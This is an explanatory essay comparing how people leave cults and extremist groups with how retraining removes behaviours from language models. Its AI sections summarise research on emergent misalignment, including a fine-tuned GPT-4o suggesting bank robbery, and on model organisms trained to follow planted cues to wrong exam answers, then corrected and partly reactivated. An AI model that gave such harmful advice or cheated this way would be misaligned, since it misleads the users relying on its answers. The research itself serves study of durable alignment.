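# Do newly formed commitments last? Human deconversion compared with retraining language models

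## What is being compared, and how persistence is measured

Psychologists and sociologists have long studied how people take up religious and political commitments and later give them up. AI researchers now do similar work with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They train a new behaviour into a model, then check whether further training removes it. Both groups are asking how hard a new commitment is to undo.

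A twenty-year-old student might join a new religious movement (a recently founded religious group, which critics often call a cult). She drops her course, moves in with other members and spends her evenings recruiting. A year later, after a quarrel with a leader, she goes home and enrols again.

The language model case is a real experiment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank. Training on insecure computer code also produced malicious answers to unrelated questions, but a short round of further training on secure code or correct health advice nearly eliminated them. Researchers call the initial change emergent misalignment, because a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful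 behaviour, and they call the reversal re-alignment.

The student and the model each acquired a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, and each appears to have lost it. But the student may still pray in private, and the model may still contain whatever produced the bad answers.

### What changes in a convert

Conversion changes a person's purposes, values, beliefs and sense of identity, but mostly leaves their basic temperament as it was. Radicalization changes people in much the same way. *Parents' Perspectives on Radicalization* (Sikkens, van San and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition by the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko, who describe radicalization as a shift in beliefs, feelings and behaviour towards greater support for a political conflict, which may lead to legal activism as well as to violence. *Toward a Constructivist Model of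 Radicalization and Deradicalization* (Winter and Feixas, 2019) proposes that events first undermine a person's way of making sense of the world, and a radical outlook then supplies a new identity and a more certain picture. In the model set out in *Radicalization Leading to Violence*, the driving force is a wish to matter to people whose respect counts, which grows stronger after failure or humiliation.

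Consolidation, the point at which scattered tendencies become one organised commitment, is hard to date. Sikkens and colleagues interviewed 48 young people in Belgium and the Netherlands who held or had once held extreme ideals. Their search for an ideology had begun between the ages of 10 and 19, and they radicalized at 16.7 on average. A study that measures from first contact will therefore report longer commitments than one that measures from full membership.

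Doctrine may be only a small part of the commitment. *From Envy to Radicalization* points to recruits who adopt the ideology late, and to extremists who switch from the far left to the far right. If doctrine is that interchangeable, a change in stated belief is a poor measure of whether the commitment has ended.

### Deconversion, disengagement and deradicalization

Deconversion means giving up a religious or ideological commitment, including its beliefs. Streib (2012), in *Deconversion*, lists five characteristics: loss of particular religious experiences, intellectual doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering, and disaffiliation from the community, of which ending one's membership is only a part. Streib also distinguishes between people who lose belief and affiliation together, those who join another group (possibly a stricter one), and those who leave the organisation but keep up belief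 and practice in private. The difference shows in survey data from 2008. Among people who had dropped their childhood affiliation and taken up no other, 46.7% in the United States still described themselves as spiritual, compared with 16.7% in Germany.

Research on extremism makes a different distinction, between disengagement and deradicalization. At a Wilson Center event, the terrorism researcher John Horgan described disengagement as a change in behaviour, usually an end to participation in terrorism, and deradicalization as a change in belief. Feddes, in *Socio-psychological factors involved in measures of disengagement and deradicalization*, notes that people often stop acting for a cause while still believing in it.

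The student who went home has disengaged, but her parents cannot tell from her return alone whether she has deconverted.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. The model has billions of them, and they encode any disposition it has.

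Training adjusts them. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the larger its training error, E. An algorithm then works out the gradient, which is how much E would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

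new weights = old weights − η × gradient of E

The factor η is the learning rate. It sets how far each update moves the weights, so the number of examples it took to undo a behaviour means little without the learning rate.

Developers apply this procedure in stages. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of general text to produce a model that can continue almost any document. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that when answers run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning gives the model about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised learning.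 Safety training is supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter. The model then uses W + (α/r)BA in place of each weight matrix W, where A and B are two thin matrices, r is their rank (how thin they are) and α is a constant. For an eight-billion-weight Llama model, an adapter of rank 1 has about three million trainable numbers. Thinking Machines found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, though its best learning rate is about ten times higher. The two methods still change the model differently inside. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that they leave weight matrices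 with very different structure. As long as an adapter stays separate, a developer can detach it and get the earlier model back exactly, which is not possible with any human commitment.

### Four measures of persistence

Most of the model examples below come from one set-up, described in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw so that it can be studied. They fine-tuned two open models on 2,000 exam questions, most of which included a planted cue, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had named the answer. The cue pointed to a wrong option, and the training answers followed it. The researchers then measured how often a model switched to the planted option on questions it had answered correctly without the cue. For GPT-OSS-20B, this rate was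 26.1% before the training and 70.3% after it, so "back to normal" for this model means a rate of about 26%, rather than zero.

**Loss without any intervention.** In a survey Streib reviews, some Americans who had left their childhood religion said they had simply drifted away. If nobody updates the cheating model's weights, it will have the same tendency to cheat in ten years, so this measure is always zero for models. People keep having experiences that can affect their commitments, so in human studies "no intervention" can only mean that nobody set out to change the person's mind.

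**Loss under unrelated experience or training.** Feddes reports that people leave extremist groups because they want to start a family, or because membership is hard to combine with a job and outside friends. These reasons need not involve the ideology. The counterpart in models is untargeted training, on data unrelated to the behaviour in question. In one case reported by He et al., a failed correction left the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with a cheating rate of about 75%, and training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems then lowered the rate to about 5%. However, the failed correction had also severely reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, so this was not a typical case. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), by contrast, a model that had memorised a secret string kept it, with a probability above 0.999, after a training step on background text that did not contain the secret.

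**Loss under targeted correction.** For people, targeted correction comes from an exit programme or a former member who talks someone through leaving. Feddes regards help from outside the group as critical in most cases. He and colleagues corrected the cheating model by supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 new questions with the same kinds of cue, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. This cut the cheating rate in GPT-OSS-20B from 70.3% to 5.9%, well below the original model's rate. Easy correction is common in the emergent-misalignment work too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found little misalignment left after most pairings of bad and good data, in three model families. The speed of such results may be misleading, though. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), re-alignment at first looked almost immediate, partly because of superficial features of the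 training data. Once the researchers had evened these out, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

**Return after apparent loss.** A former member may rejoin. Feddes describes the pull to return, reporting that some ex-extremists said the group had been everything to them and that leaving felt like falling into a void. A person who leaves one extreme movement for its opposite is harder to classify, because the old way of life may have fully returned even though the old doctrine has not. In models, this return is called reactivation, and it can happen in two ways. After the supervised correction just described, training on 2,000 of the original cheating examples brought the rate back up to 35.5%. Training on harmless reasoning data alone raised it from 5.9% to 11.1%.

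Human studies mostly count people, so a 70% loss means that seven in ten have left. Model studies mostly count answers from a single model, so a 70% loss means that the model misbehaves 70% less often.

### Removed or only suppressed

Training that stops a behaviour may have removed whatever produced it, or may only have blocked its expression. Residue is anything that remains after a commitment has gone, whether habits and feelings in a person or internal traces in a model.

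In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a model can stop showing a behaviour before it loses the internal trace of it. They pretrained a small model on English and French passages, then continued with English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth update. Internally, it still distinguished real French sentences from the same tokens in shuffled order, and this ability decayed only after about a hundred updates. While the ability lasted, the model produced French again as soon as the researchers reintroduced it, but afterwards it relearned French much less well. In an artificial grammar, where they could track each rule separately, the internal trace lasted orders of magnitude longer than the behaviour.

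Their explanation is based on the learning rate, η. With their optimiser, each update moves a weight by roughly η, whatever the size of the gradient. In t steps, a weight travels about ηt if the updates all push the same way, but only about η√t if they point in random directions. Covering a distance d therefore takes d/η steps in the first case and (d/η)² in the second. The measurements fit this, since tripling the learning rate stopped the behaviour about three times sooner and erased the internal trace about nine times sooner. So the training actively pushes the behaviour out, while the trace wears away through accumulated noise. Speaking French is more a skill than a disposition, and the team saw the same gap in larger coding models only in limited cases. However, the mechanism does not obviously depend on what the model is forgetting.

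The GPT-4o experiment contains a hint of the same thing. After re-alignment, the model trained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain may reverse the change, and that examples from other domains mainly suppress its spread.

One way to test whether information persists in a model is to use a probe, a small classifier that detects information in the model's internal activity. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, an edit stopped the model from producing its secret, but the probe still detected the secret perfectly, and a single training step on the secret made the model produce it again.

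The other way to measure persistence is to retrain the model and watch how fast the behaviour returns. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) took models that had scored 0% on a set of "forgotten" facts and retrained them on a tenth of those facts. In the most marked case, accuracy on the remaining facts rose above 60%. However, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning on questions about some people improved a model's answers about entirely different people, where there was no knowledge to carry over, so some of any apparent recovery may just be practice with the format.

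Testing whether a trait was removed or only suppressed requires a control, a model that never had the trait and gets the same retraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) frames the problem this way for retraining on harmless data, which should not produce the trait in the control. *UNO* (2025) made the comparison with image generators. For faces, every "unlearned" model regained the forgotten attribute more readily than the control learned it, which points to suppression. For handwritten digits, every unlearned model did so less readily than the control.

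The cheating model's old habit came back more slowly than it first formed, the opposite of what we would expect by that standard if the habit were merely hidden. The first 2,000 examples took an untouched model to 70.3%, while 2,000 after correction took the model only to 35.5%. This is weak evidence that the correction removed the habit, because the two rounds may have used different settings and the correction had specifically trained the model to resist such cues.

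Researchers can't observe what a convert would have been like without converting, so the closest comparison is with a record of the same person from before the conversion. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used such records from an eleven-wave survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults. These records can show whether people who leave a religion return to their earlier beliefs and well-being, but not how quickly they would convert a second time, which no ethics board would let a researcher test.

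## How many converts and extremists leave: follow-up counts and official records

In the 1970s many parents in Britain and the United States feared that a son or daughter who joined the Unification Church would never leave without help. Sun Myung Moon had founded this new religious movement in Seoul in 1954, and outsiders called its members Moonies. Newspapers and campaigners claimed that its recruiters used brainwashing that hardly anyone could resist or reverse. Some parents acted on that claim and paid to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed".

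Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, checked the claim by counting how many people joined and how many left. It took her about two years to get access on her own terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members. She interviewed members for eight hours or more at a time, lived in the church's centres, and tracked over a thousand people who attended its residential workshops in the London area during 1979. Barker (2011) reports in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% of these attendees never joined, and that most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years. She had already concluded in *Religious Movements* (1986) that mind control could hardly explain why people belonged.

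Barker's 1984 book about the study, *The Making of a Moonie*, has a more detailed breakdown. Writers on cults usually quote its figures as 8% who joined for more than a week and fewer than 4% who were still members in 1981. The Spectator's review (1984) gave them as 10% and 4%.

### From one workshop intake to a yearly rate

The percentage who leave depends heavily on where the count begins. Suppose that exactly 1,000 people attended workshops, 80 joined for more than a week and 40 were members two years later. Then 96% of those who attended had gone, compared with half of those who joined. (The usual version of Barker's count has slightly fewer than 40 remaining, so both shares were a little higher.) To learn how long commitments last, we have to start with the 80 who joined, because 920 of the 960 who had gone never made a commitment. Barker's archived data, which British Religion in Numbers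 catalogues, also include 1,621 people who applied to attend workshops in 1978 and 1979, and counting from them could give an even higher percentage.

Losing half the members in two years works out at slightly more than 25% a year, because the second year's losses come out of a smaller group. If the risk of leaving is constant, the share who stay each year, r, must satisfy r × r = 40/80:

r = √(40/80) ≈ 0.71

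So about 29% of members left each year. The Spectator's figures, with 40 remaining out of 100, give 37%.

This calculation assumes that members are as likely to leave after one week as after eighteen months, which is the least plausible of its assumptions. It also assumes that everyone had two full years in which to leave, that Barker traced them all, and that nobody left and came back during that time.

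When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Unificationists, the chair of FAIR, a group that campaigned against cults, protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Even a rough leaving rate shows how both could have been right. If 80 people join every year and members leave at 29% a year, membership levels off at roughly 230, even after a thousand people have joined.

James Beckford, another British sociologist, estimated that about 75% of the church's British recruits left within a year, and called this a "revolving door". His estimate and Barker's figures cannot both be true of the same people. Even if everyone who had any further involvement after Barker's workshops (about 100 people) counts as a recruit, some 40% of them were still members after two years, whereas Beckford's estimate leaves only 25% after one. Beckford used documents and interviews, including 26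 with former members. Barker followed an intake from the start, which is a better way to measure the rate of leaving.

The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter found nearly the same rate of joining among workshop participants as Barker did. His study *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) followed 104 people through the church's 21-day sequence of workshops in the United States. 71% dropped out after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined did not believe the doctrine more firmly or feel closer to the group than people who dropped out late in the sequence, but they had weaker personal ties outside the group.

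These figures don't settle whether the church manipulated people. Defenders of the brainwashing account reply that getting 4% of participants to commit full-time is remarkable for a short workshop. They add that a high dropout rate doesn't show how much influence the church has over the people who stay. That is a fair point, and testing it requires figures on long-standing members.

### Why long-standing members leave less often

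Galanter followed 305 long-standing members who were engaged to be married, and reported in *"Moonies" get married* (1986) that 95% were still active three years later. By then 85% had married the partner Moon chose for them. That is a loss of about 1.7% a year, compared with 29% in Barker's intake. Contentment does not seem to explain the low loss, since the members' psychological well-being was below that of the general population. Galanter's analysis suggested that their ties to the group made up for the distress these marriages caused.

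A falling rate of departure could mean that members become more committed over time, but it could also arise if nobody's commitment changed. For example, Barker's 80 joiners might have consisted of 45 people who were trying the church out and had a 70% chance of leaving in any year, and 35 who suited it and had a 2% chance. These numbers are invented, but they leave 38 members after two years, which matches what Barker found. The share of remaining members who leave each year would then fall from 40% in the first year to 21% in the second, 9% in the third and 4% in the fourth, because the people most likely to leave would tend to go first.

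To separate hardening from this kind of sorting, researchers must follow individuals and measure their attachment repeatedly. If longer training makes a behaviour harder to remove from a single language model, sorting cannot be the reason, because the model has no members who could leave.

Galanter's sample was also extreme, because everyone in it was loyal enough to let Moon choose their spouse. Other movements kept very few of their recruits over the long run. Richardson reports in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that more than 57,000 people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, and that about 3,000 adult members remained. That is about 5%, and the share of converts who stayed was probably lower, because some of the 3,000 may have grown up in the movement. Either few members of The Family were as loyal as Galanter's couples, or members that loyal also kept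 leaving.

The Canadian psychoanalyst Saul Levine reported losses almost as high. His book *Radical Departures* is about young people who abruptly left home for authoritarian groups, and according to Kirkus Reviews, about 90% of them came back. His cases included Hare Krishna devotees, students at an Orthodox yeshiva in Jerusalem and a militant cell in Italy, and he regarded the whole episode as a rehearsal for separating from one's parents. But a 90% return rate is hard to interpret without a time span. A group that lost 29% of its members a year would lose 90% of them in under seven years, while in the invented group above, more than a third of the joiners would still be members after ten.

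Few movements keep good enough records to show how many members leave. New Acropolis, a school of philosophy that its critics call a cult, is an exception because French law required it to keep complete records of its members' yearly fees. Introvigne (1999), in *Defectors, Ordinary Leavetakers and Apostates*, found 530 people who had stopped paying between January 1986 and April 1997. Core membership was 701 in 1986, 710 in 1991 and 260 in 1997. If it changed steadily between those dates, about 8% of members left each year. That is far below Barker's 29%, but people had to complete a course before becoming core members of New Acropolis, and the least interested had presumably left by then. Membership totals alone don't measure turnover. The 1986 and 1991 totals are almost identical, but any number of people could have left in between as long as others replaced them.

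Surveys of former members report longer stays. Williams and Raghavan's *Do Prior Religious Beliefs Play A Role in Cult Susceptibility* found that Christians who had joined a Christian group stayed for an average of 16.9 years, while people whose group did not match their earlier religion stayed for about 12. Half of Barker's intake had left within two years. Someone who spent only two weeks in a group has little reason to answer a questionnaire for former cult members, so these surveys will mostly reach people who stayed a long time.

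### Children who grow up in a movement

Converts choose to join a movement and can return to an earlier life. Barker (2014) points out in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* that they remember other beliefs and an earlier identity. Members' children know little of the outside world and have no earlier identity to return to.

She also observes that converts tend to be more zealous than people born into a religion, but often leave as quickly as they joined. In 1979 Barker asked 425 members of the Unification Church when they had first accepted that Moon was the Messiah. Barker (2018) recalls in *The Unification Church* that only three replied that they were still uncertain, and nobody chose the answer that he was not. She admits that the question was loaded. Even so, almost all of them professed the church's central belief at a time when half of its new recruits were leaving within two years.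 The strength of people's professed belief is evidently a poor predictor of how long they will stay.

Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort of children raised in the Unification Church left, even though having no previous life to return to might have kept them in longer. Many of the first children in the Children of God and the Hare Krishna movement left too. Barker explains that these first children often felt their movement had treated them badly. During the 1970s, Moon expected Unificationist mothers to leave their young children with minders while they raised funds and worked as missionaries. Many of those children are now bitter about having to support ageing parents, some of whom worked for years for little or no pay and have no pension.

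Barker thinks that later cohorts may be more likely to stay. A movement can't expel difficult children as it can difficult converts, so it tends to drop some of its demands as the children grow up. This complicates any count, because the people who stay are in a milder group than the one their parents joined.

Yearly departure rates are also hard to apply to children raised in a movement. Young children cannot leave, so the rate can only be counted from their teens, when they have already been exposed to the movement for longer than most converts ever are. Most of the first Unificationist children left the church despite this upbringing. Their unhappiness may explain why, but their leaving is still evidence against the idea that long exposure is enough to make a commitment permanent.

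### Released extremists who offend again

Governments keep better records of extremists than anyone keeps of converts, but they record crimes rather than beliefs. Hodwitz (2021), in *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)*, assembled a database of 629 people whom US authorities had prosecuted for terrorism-related offences since September 2001. By 2020, 354 were back in the community, and 11 of those (3.1%) had offended again. Another nine had offended in prison. For comparison, the Department of Justice found that police rearrested 44% of a sample of ordinary offenders within a year of release and 68% within three years.

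Releases were spread fairly evenly over two decades, so the average person had been out for about ten years. That makes roughly one reoffender for every 300 person-years of freedom. Hodwitz also collected figures from elsewhere, most of them similarly low:

| Where and when | People | What counted as a return | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001–2020 | 354 | any new offence | 3.1% |
| Belgium, 1990–2019 | 557 | reoffending | 2.3%, nearly double with suspected re-engagement |
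| United Kingdom, 2013–2019 | 196 | a further terrorism conviction | 3% |
| Netherlands, 2012–2018 | 189 | reoffending | just under 6% |
| Northern Ireland, from 1998 | 453 | rearrest within 13 years | 5% |
| Guantánamo, to 2019 | 729 | re-engagement, as judged by US intelligence | about 17%, or 30% with suspected cases |

Guantánamo stands apart, but most of its detainees had never faced a trial, and intelligence officials rather than courts decided who had gone back.

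Altier, Boyle and Horgan reached a very different result in *Returning to the Fight* (2021). They used 87 autobiographies by people from more than seventy terrorist groups and identified 185 separate episodes of involvement, just over two per author. By their count, 52 of 85 authors (61%) went back after leaving, which is similar to the reoffending rate for ordinary crime.

### Why the rates range from 3% to 61%

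Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a return. Most official figures require a new arrest or conviction. Usman Khan, who had served a prison sentence for planning terrorism, killed two people near London Bridge in November 2019. Police shot him dead, so a count of new convictions misses him. Adding suspected cases nearly doubled the rate both in Belgium and at Guantánamo. Hodwitz counts any new crime, political or not, so some of the 11 American reoffenders may have broken the law for reasons unrelated to their old cause.

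Length of follow-up matters too. In Hodwitz's first count, in 2018, 4 of 247 released offenders (1.6%) had reoffended. Two years later the rate was 3.1%. Hodwitz had wanted to know whether extremists simply take longer than other offenders to reoffend. The increase gives some support to this idea, but it rests on seven extra cases. The Northern Irish figure suggests otherwise, since it was still only 5% after 13 years. An autobiography may cover a longer period still, sometimes most of a life.

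Even if a wider definition doubled the American 3% and a longer follow-up doubled it again, the result would be only 12%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from who is in each sample. Peace Science Digest describes the autobiographies as English-language books from 1912 to 2011, some by people who were still involved when they wrote. Leaders with long careers are more likely to write memoirs than someone who raised money for a cell for six months, so the sample leans towards long involvement, much as surveys of former cult members do.

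Court records tend to overstate how many extremists leave. Only about a third of the people in Hodwitz's database had convictions for violent offences. Many of the others had sent or raised money, made false statements to the authorities or broken immigration rules, and some of them may never have been very committed. None of the 96 people who received no prison sentence offended again.

Low reoffending can also have causes other than a loss of commitment. American courts ordered supervised release for 78% of the people in the database, for nearly eight years on average, so many knew an officer was watching them. Prison terms averaged 12.5 years, and people come out considerably older. Altier, Boyle and Horgan found that terrorists become less likely to return to terrorism as they age.

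The autobiographies are more useful for showing who goes back than for estimating how many do. People were more likely to return if they held radical beliefs or had contact with associates who were still involved. After the researchers accounted for beliefs and contacts, marriage, children and a job did not commonly protect people from returning, at least in the short term. This seems to conflict with Feddes's evidence that family and work draw people out of extremist groups, but both findings can hold if a family gives someone a reason to leave without being enough to stop old convictions and friends from drawing them back.

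Altier, Boyle and Horgan found one large exception to the high rate of return, in cases where an entire group chose to disarm. The Northern Irish prisoners were released under the 1998 peace agreement, so their low rate of rearrest fits this exception. It may reflect the end of the organised campaign more than any change in the individuals.

### What a head count misses

Every figure so far depends on someone noticing a departure or a return. Barker notes that the Unification Church's converts were more likely to be counted than its defectors. The movement wanted to look successful and its opponents wanted it to look threatening, so both had a motive to overstate its size. Membership later became harder to define because people could not agree on whether to include the children.

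Researchers never find some former members. When Introvigne mailed a questionnaire to all 530 former members of New Acropolis, 236 copies came back, mostly because the person had moved. Another 174 people did not reply, leaving 120 responses. Introvigne argues that most former members of any such group are invisible, since they don't care to discuss their old affiliation and only a membership list shows that they exist. The angriest ones are much easier to find, because groups that campaign against cults give them a platform.

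Returns can also go unrecorded. Hodwitz lists better concealment as one possible reason for the low American rate, but concedes that this cannot be tested with the database. The database also excludes anyone the United States deported, whatever they did next.

Even a perfect record of who left would show only that people disengaged, not that they deconverted or deradicalized. Among the former members who answered Introvigne, 18% said that New Acropolis was probably the right path for them and that they regretted leaving. The records list them as having left because they stopped paying the yearly fee.

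## Outside attempts to reverse a commitment: deprogramming and rehabilitation

Most people who leave a movement do so on their own initiative, but a language model changes only when somebody retrains it. The closest human counterpart to retraining is an attempt by outsiders to undo a person's commitment. Parents tried this with young converts in the 1970s and 1980s, and governments now try it with detained extremists.

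### How deprogrammers worked

Deprogrammers took the idea of brainwashing literally and reasoned that if a movement had programmed a recruit, they could reverse the process by taking the recruit away and arguing. A team, often including former cult members, held the convert in a motel room, a cabin or the family home. Team members talked about their own lives, got the convert to recall life before the group, and disputed the group's teachings. They also interrupted chanting and meditation, which they regarded as self-hypnosis, and watched for a sign that the convert had renounced the group, a moment some called "snapping".

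The converts were mostly adults, so holding them against their will was normally a crime. Some parents first asked a judge for a conservatorship, an order that gives one adult legal control over another, usually because of mental incapacity. There was little evidence of incapacity. Ungerleider and Wellisch (1979), in *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, interviewed and tested 50 current and former members of various groups and found no insanity or mental illness in the legal sense. Anthony, in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy* (1979–80), objected that people arguing for legal support of deprogramming attributed conversion entirely to recruiters' techniques and ignored converts' own reasons for joining.

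Some deprogrammings were violent. Carol Giambalvo, who worked for the Cult Awareness Network in the 1980s, later described beatings, handcuffs, weapons and rape, though she said these happened in a minority of cases. Even a gentle abduction raised an ethical problem, because deprogrammers isolated young adults and pressured them until their beliefs gave way, which is close to what they accused the movements of doing. By the end of the 1980s forced deprogramming had become rare, partly because practitioners feared lawsuits. Many had turned to exit counselling, which members are supposed to be free to leave.

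### What a 63% success rate means

In 1982 the psychologist Michael Langone placed a questionnaire in a newspaper for people worried about cults, and he published the results in 1984. About 1,500 parents of converts received the paper, and 94 replied. Deprogrammers had abducted 62 of their children and worked on them for an average of 8.5 days. Afterward, 39 (63%) left their group and 23 went back, though six of the 23 later left on their own. Deprogrammers claimed success rates of 75% to 85%, but in an informal count in Montreal, 8 of 23 people went back, a rate close to Langone's.

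The survey had no comparison group, so we have to work out from other figures what would have happened without the abductions. At 29% a year, the rate in Barker's intake, fewer than 1% of members would leave in any period of 8.5 days. Deprogramming evidently got many people out sooner than they would have gone. But at the same yearly rate, 63% of members would leave within three years anyway:

0.71^t = 0.37, so t ≈ 2.9 years

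At 1.7% a year, the departure rate among Galanter's engaged couples, members would stay for an average of nearly sixty years. Deprogramming therefore mostly hastened the departure of new recruits who would have left anyway. It could have made a lifelong difference for long-standing members, if it worked as well on them as on recruits.

Langone's own sample allows a rougher comparison. Of the roughly thirty converts whom deprogrammers had not abducted, 16 had left voluntarily by the time their parents replied. Of the 62 who were abducted, 45 (73%) had left, including six who did so later. The share who left was about 20 percentage points higher among the abducted, but parents chose whom to abduct. The true effect of deprogramming was larger if parents resorted to it only when a child seemed unreachable, and smaller if they acted when a child was already wavering, which Langone thought possible.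 Like surveys of former members, the sample also leaves out many people who left early.

Deprogramming could also backfire. One parent reported that the group treated a son like a hero for resisting it. Of the 23 people who went back, 17 were still members at the time of the survey. The abduction may have strengthened their commitment, or they may have been the most committed to begin with. Ungerleider and Wellisch found that length of membership differed among people who returned after deprogramming, people who left after it and people who left without it, so the outcome probably depended on the convert as well as the method.

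Sociologists such as Barker took the high rate of voluntary departure as evidence against brainwashing, and therefore against any need for deprogramming. Psychologists who worked with former members were more worried about harm. Langone accepted that many converts leave unaided, but argued that a group can still manipulate and damage people who later leave. He favoured counselling and education over abduction, and thought that many people who responded to deprogramming would also have responded to voluntary methods. The two sides therefore differed little on whether force was necessary, and the figures support the sociologists' position.

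Evidence on exit counselling from this period is very limited. One American clinic reported success in 10 of 15 cases, but it combined exit counselling with deprogramming, and its successes included some people who had not left their group but had begun to deal with a more serious problem.

### Sri Lanka's programme for former Tamil Tigers

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, known as the Tamil Tigers, fought for an independent Tamil state in Sri Lanka from 1983 until the army defeated them in May 2009. The government then put about 12,206 people it identified as members through rehabilitation centres, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Combatting Violent Extremism and Terrorism in Asia and Europe*.

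Hettiarachchi's *Rehabilitation to deradicalise detainees* describes six components of rehabilitation meant to return detainees to ordinary life, and a seventh in the community meant to sustain their progress after release. Detainees received counselling and took classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics. Tamil businesspeople, athletes and film stars mentored them. The rehabilitation centres also separated leaders from followers.

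Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, argue that if a wish to matter draws people into violence, a programme can work by offering them a trade or a place in the community that meets the same need, even if it doesn't change their minds about ideology. They contrast this with programmes in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Singapore, where Muslim clerics debate with detainees whether the Qur'an permits violence.

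Webber, Chernikova and colleagues (2017), in *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, tested whether the Sri Lankan programme changed people's views. They surveyed 490 detainees in the full programme and 111 who had access only to a minimal version, according to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*. At the start and end of a year, the detainees answered five questions about support for violent extremism and eleven about shame, humiliation and insignificance. Support for violent extremism fell in the full programme, and by more than in the minimal one. In an early analysis of a small part of the detainee population over about nine months, Kruglanski and colleagues had found no change in support for armed struggle in the comparison group.

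In a second study, Webber's team found that 179 former fighters were less extreme than 144 Tamils who had taken no part in the uprising. This resembles the result for the cheating model, which cheated less after correction than it had before anyone taught it to cheat. But people who never joined the Tigers are only a rough guide to what the fighters believed before they joined.

Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program* disputes almost every part of this account. Officials in the internment camps told people to surrender if they had spent "even a day" with the Tigers, and threatened severe consequences for anyone who didn't. Some of those who came forward were forced conscripts or had been involved for only a few days. By the government's own count, only 1,351 had been leaders or extensively involved in operations. UN investigators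 named eight rehabilitation centres as sites of torture or sexual violence. Satkunanathan's *The Treatment of Former Combatants in Post-War Sri Lanka* (2018) also documents violations, using interviews with former combatants, their families and lawyers.

These objections affect the findings as well as the ethics. Centre staff were present when detainees filled in the surveys, and a detainee who admitted supporting violence took a serious risk. The Sangam article adds that the authorities kept many people under surveillance after release. The former fighters in the second study therefore had more reason than their neighbours to give safe answers. Two co-authors, Hettiarachchi and Rohan Gunaratna, also had links to the programme they were evaluating.

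Fear alone doesn't easily explain the first study's results, because the detainees in the minimal programme were in custody too. The difference between the two groups is the best evidence that the full programme had an effect. However, the researchers matched the groups rather than assigning people at random, so conditions at the different centres could account for some of the difference. Participants in the full programme also had a year to learn which answers the staff hoped to hear.

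Kruglanski and colleagues warned early on that the change might not last, and that this would depend on who influenced people once they were home. Webber's team found that those who stayed in touch with other former fighters held more extreme views. Altier, Boyle and Horgan similarly found, in terrorists' autobiographies, that contact with active associates made a return to terrorism more likely. The Tigers' defeat may also have helped the change last, because nobody was recruiting for the old cause. *What has a little-known post-war rehabilitation programme for former combatants in Sri Lanka accomplished?* (Wickramasinghe, 2026) opens with one former Tiger, who joined at 16, a few months before the war ended. She now works with the police in her home town, and could not return to the Tigers even if she still believed in their cause.

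### A change of surroundings without a programme

Both deprogramming and rehabilitation take people out of their surroundings, which could have an effect on its own. Decker and Pyrooz (2020) studied this in *The imprisonment-extremism nexus*. They interviewed 802 men about two days before their release from prison in Texas, and 514 of them again around ten months later. The men were ordinary prisoners rather than extremists, and the study did not involve a programme to change their views.

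Each man chose the group that mattered most to him, such as his country, race or religion, then rated how far he agreed with statements about acting for it. Some statements covered legal activism, such as joining an organisation, donating, volunteering or travelling to a rally. Others covered radicalism, meaning support for illegal or violent action, including attacking police who were beating members of the group.

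The researchers reported changes as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the usual spread between people:

d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

For example, willingness to donate fell from 4.56 to 3.98 on the seven-point scale, or about 0.30 standard deviations (d ≈ −0.30, SD ≈ 1.95). Activism as a whole fell by the same number of standard deviations, so the average man after release scored at about the 38th percentile of scores from before release. Radicalism fell by 0.08 standard deviations (d = −0.08), which was too small a change to distinguish from chance.

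Activism may have fallen by more than this. The share of men who said no group mattered most to them rose from 14% to 25%, and the comparison leaves them out because the questions were about a chosen group. Radicalism was low at the start, so it had little room to fall. Prisoners also had a reason to understate it, since guards can move a man to another prison or to solitary confinement for expressing radical views. If some understated it, a real fall after release would be harder to see.

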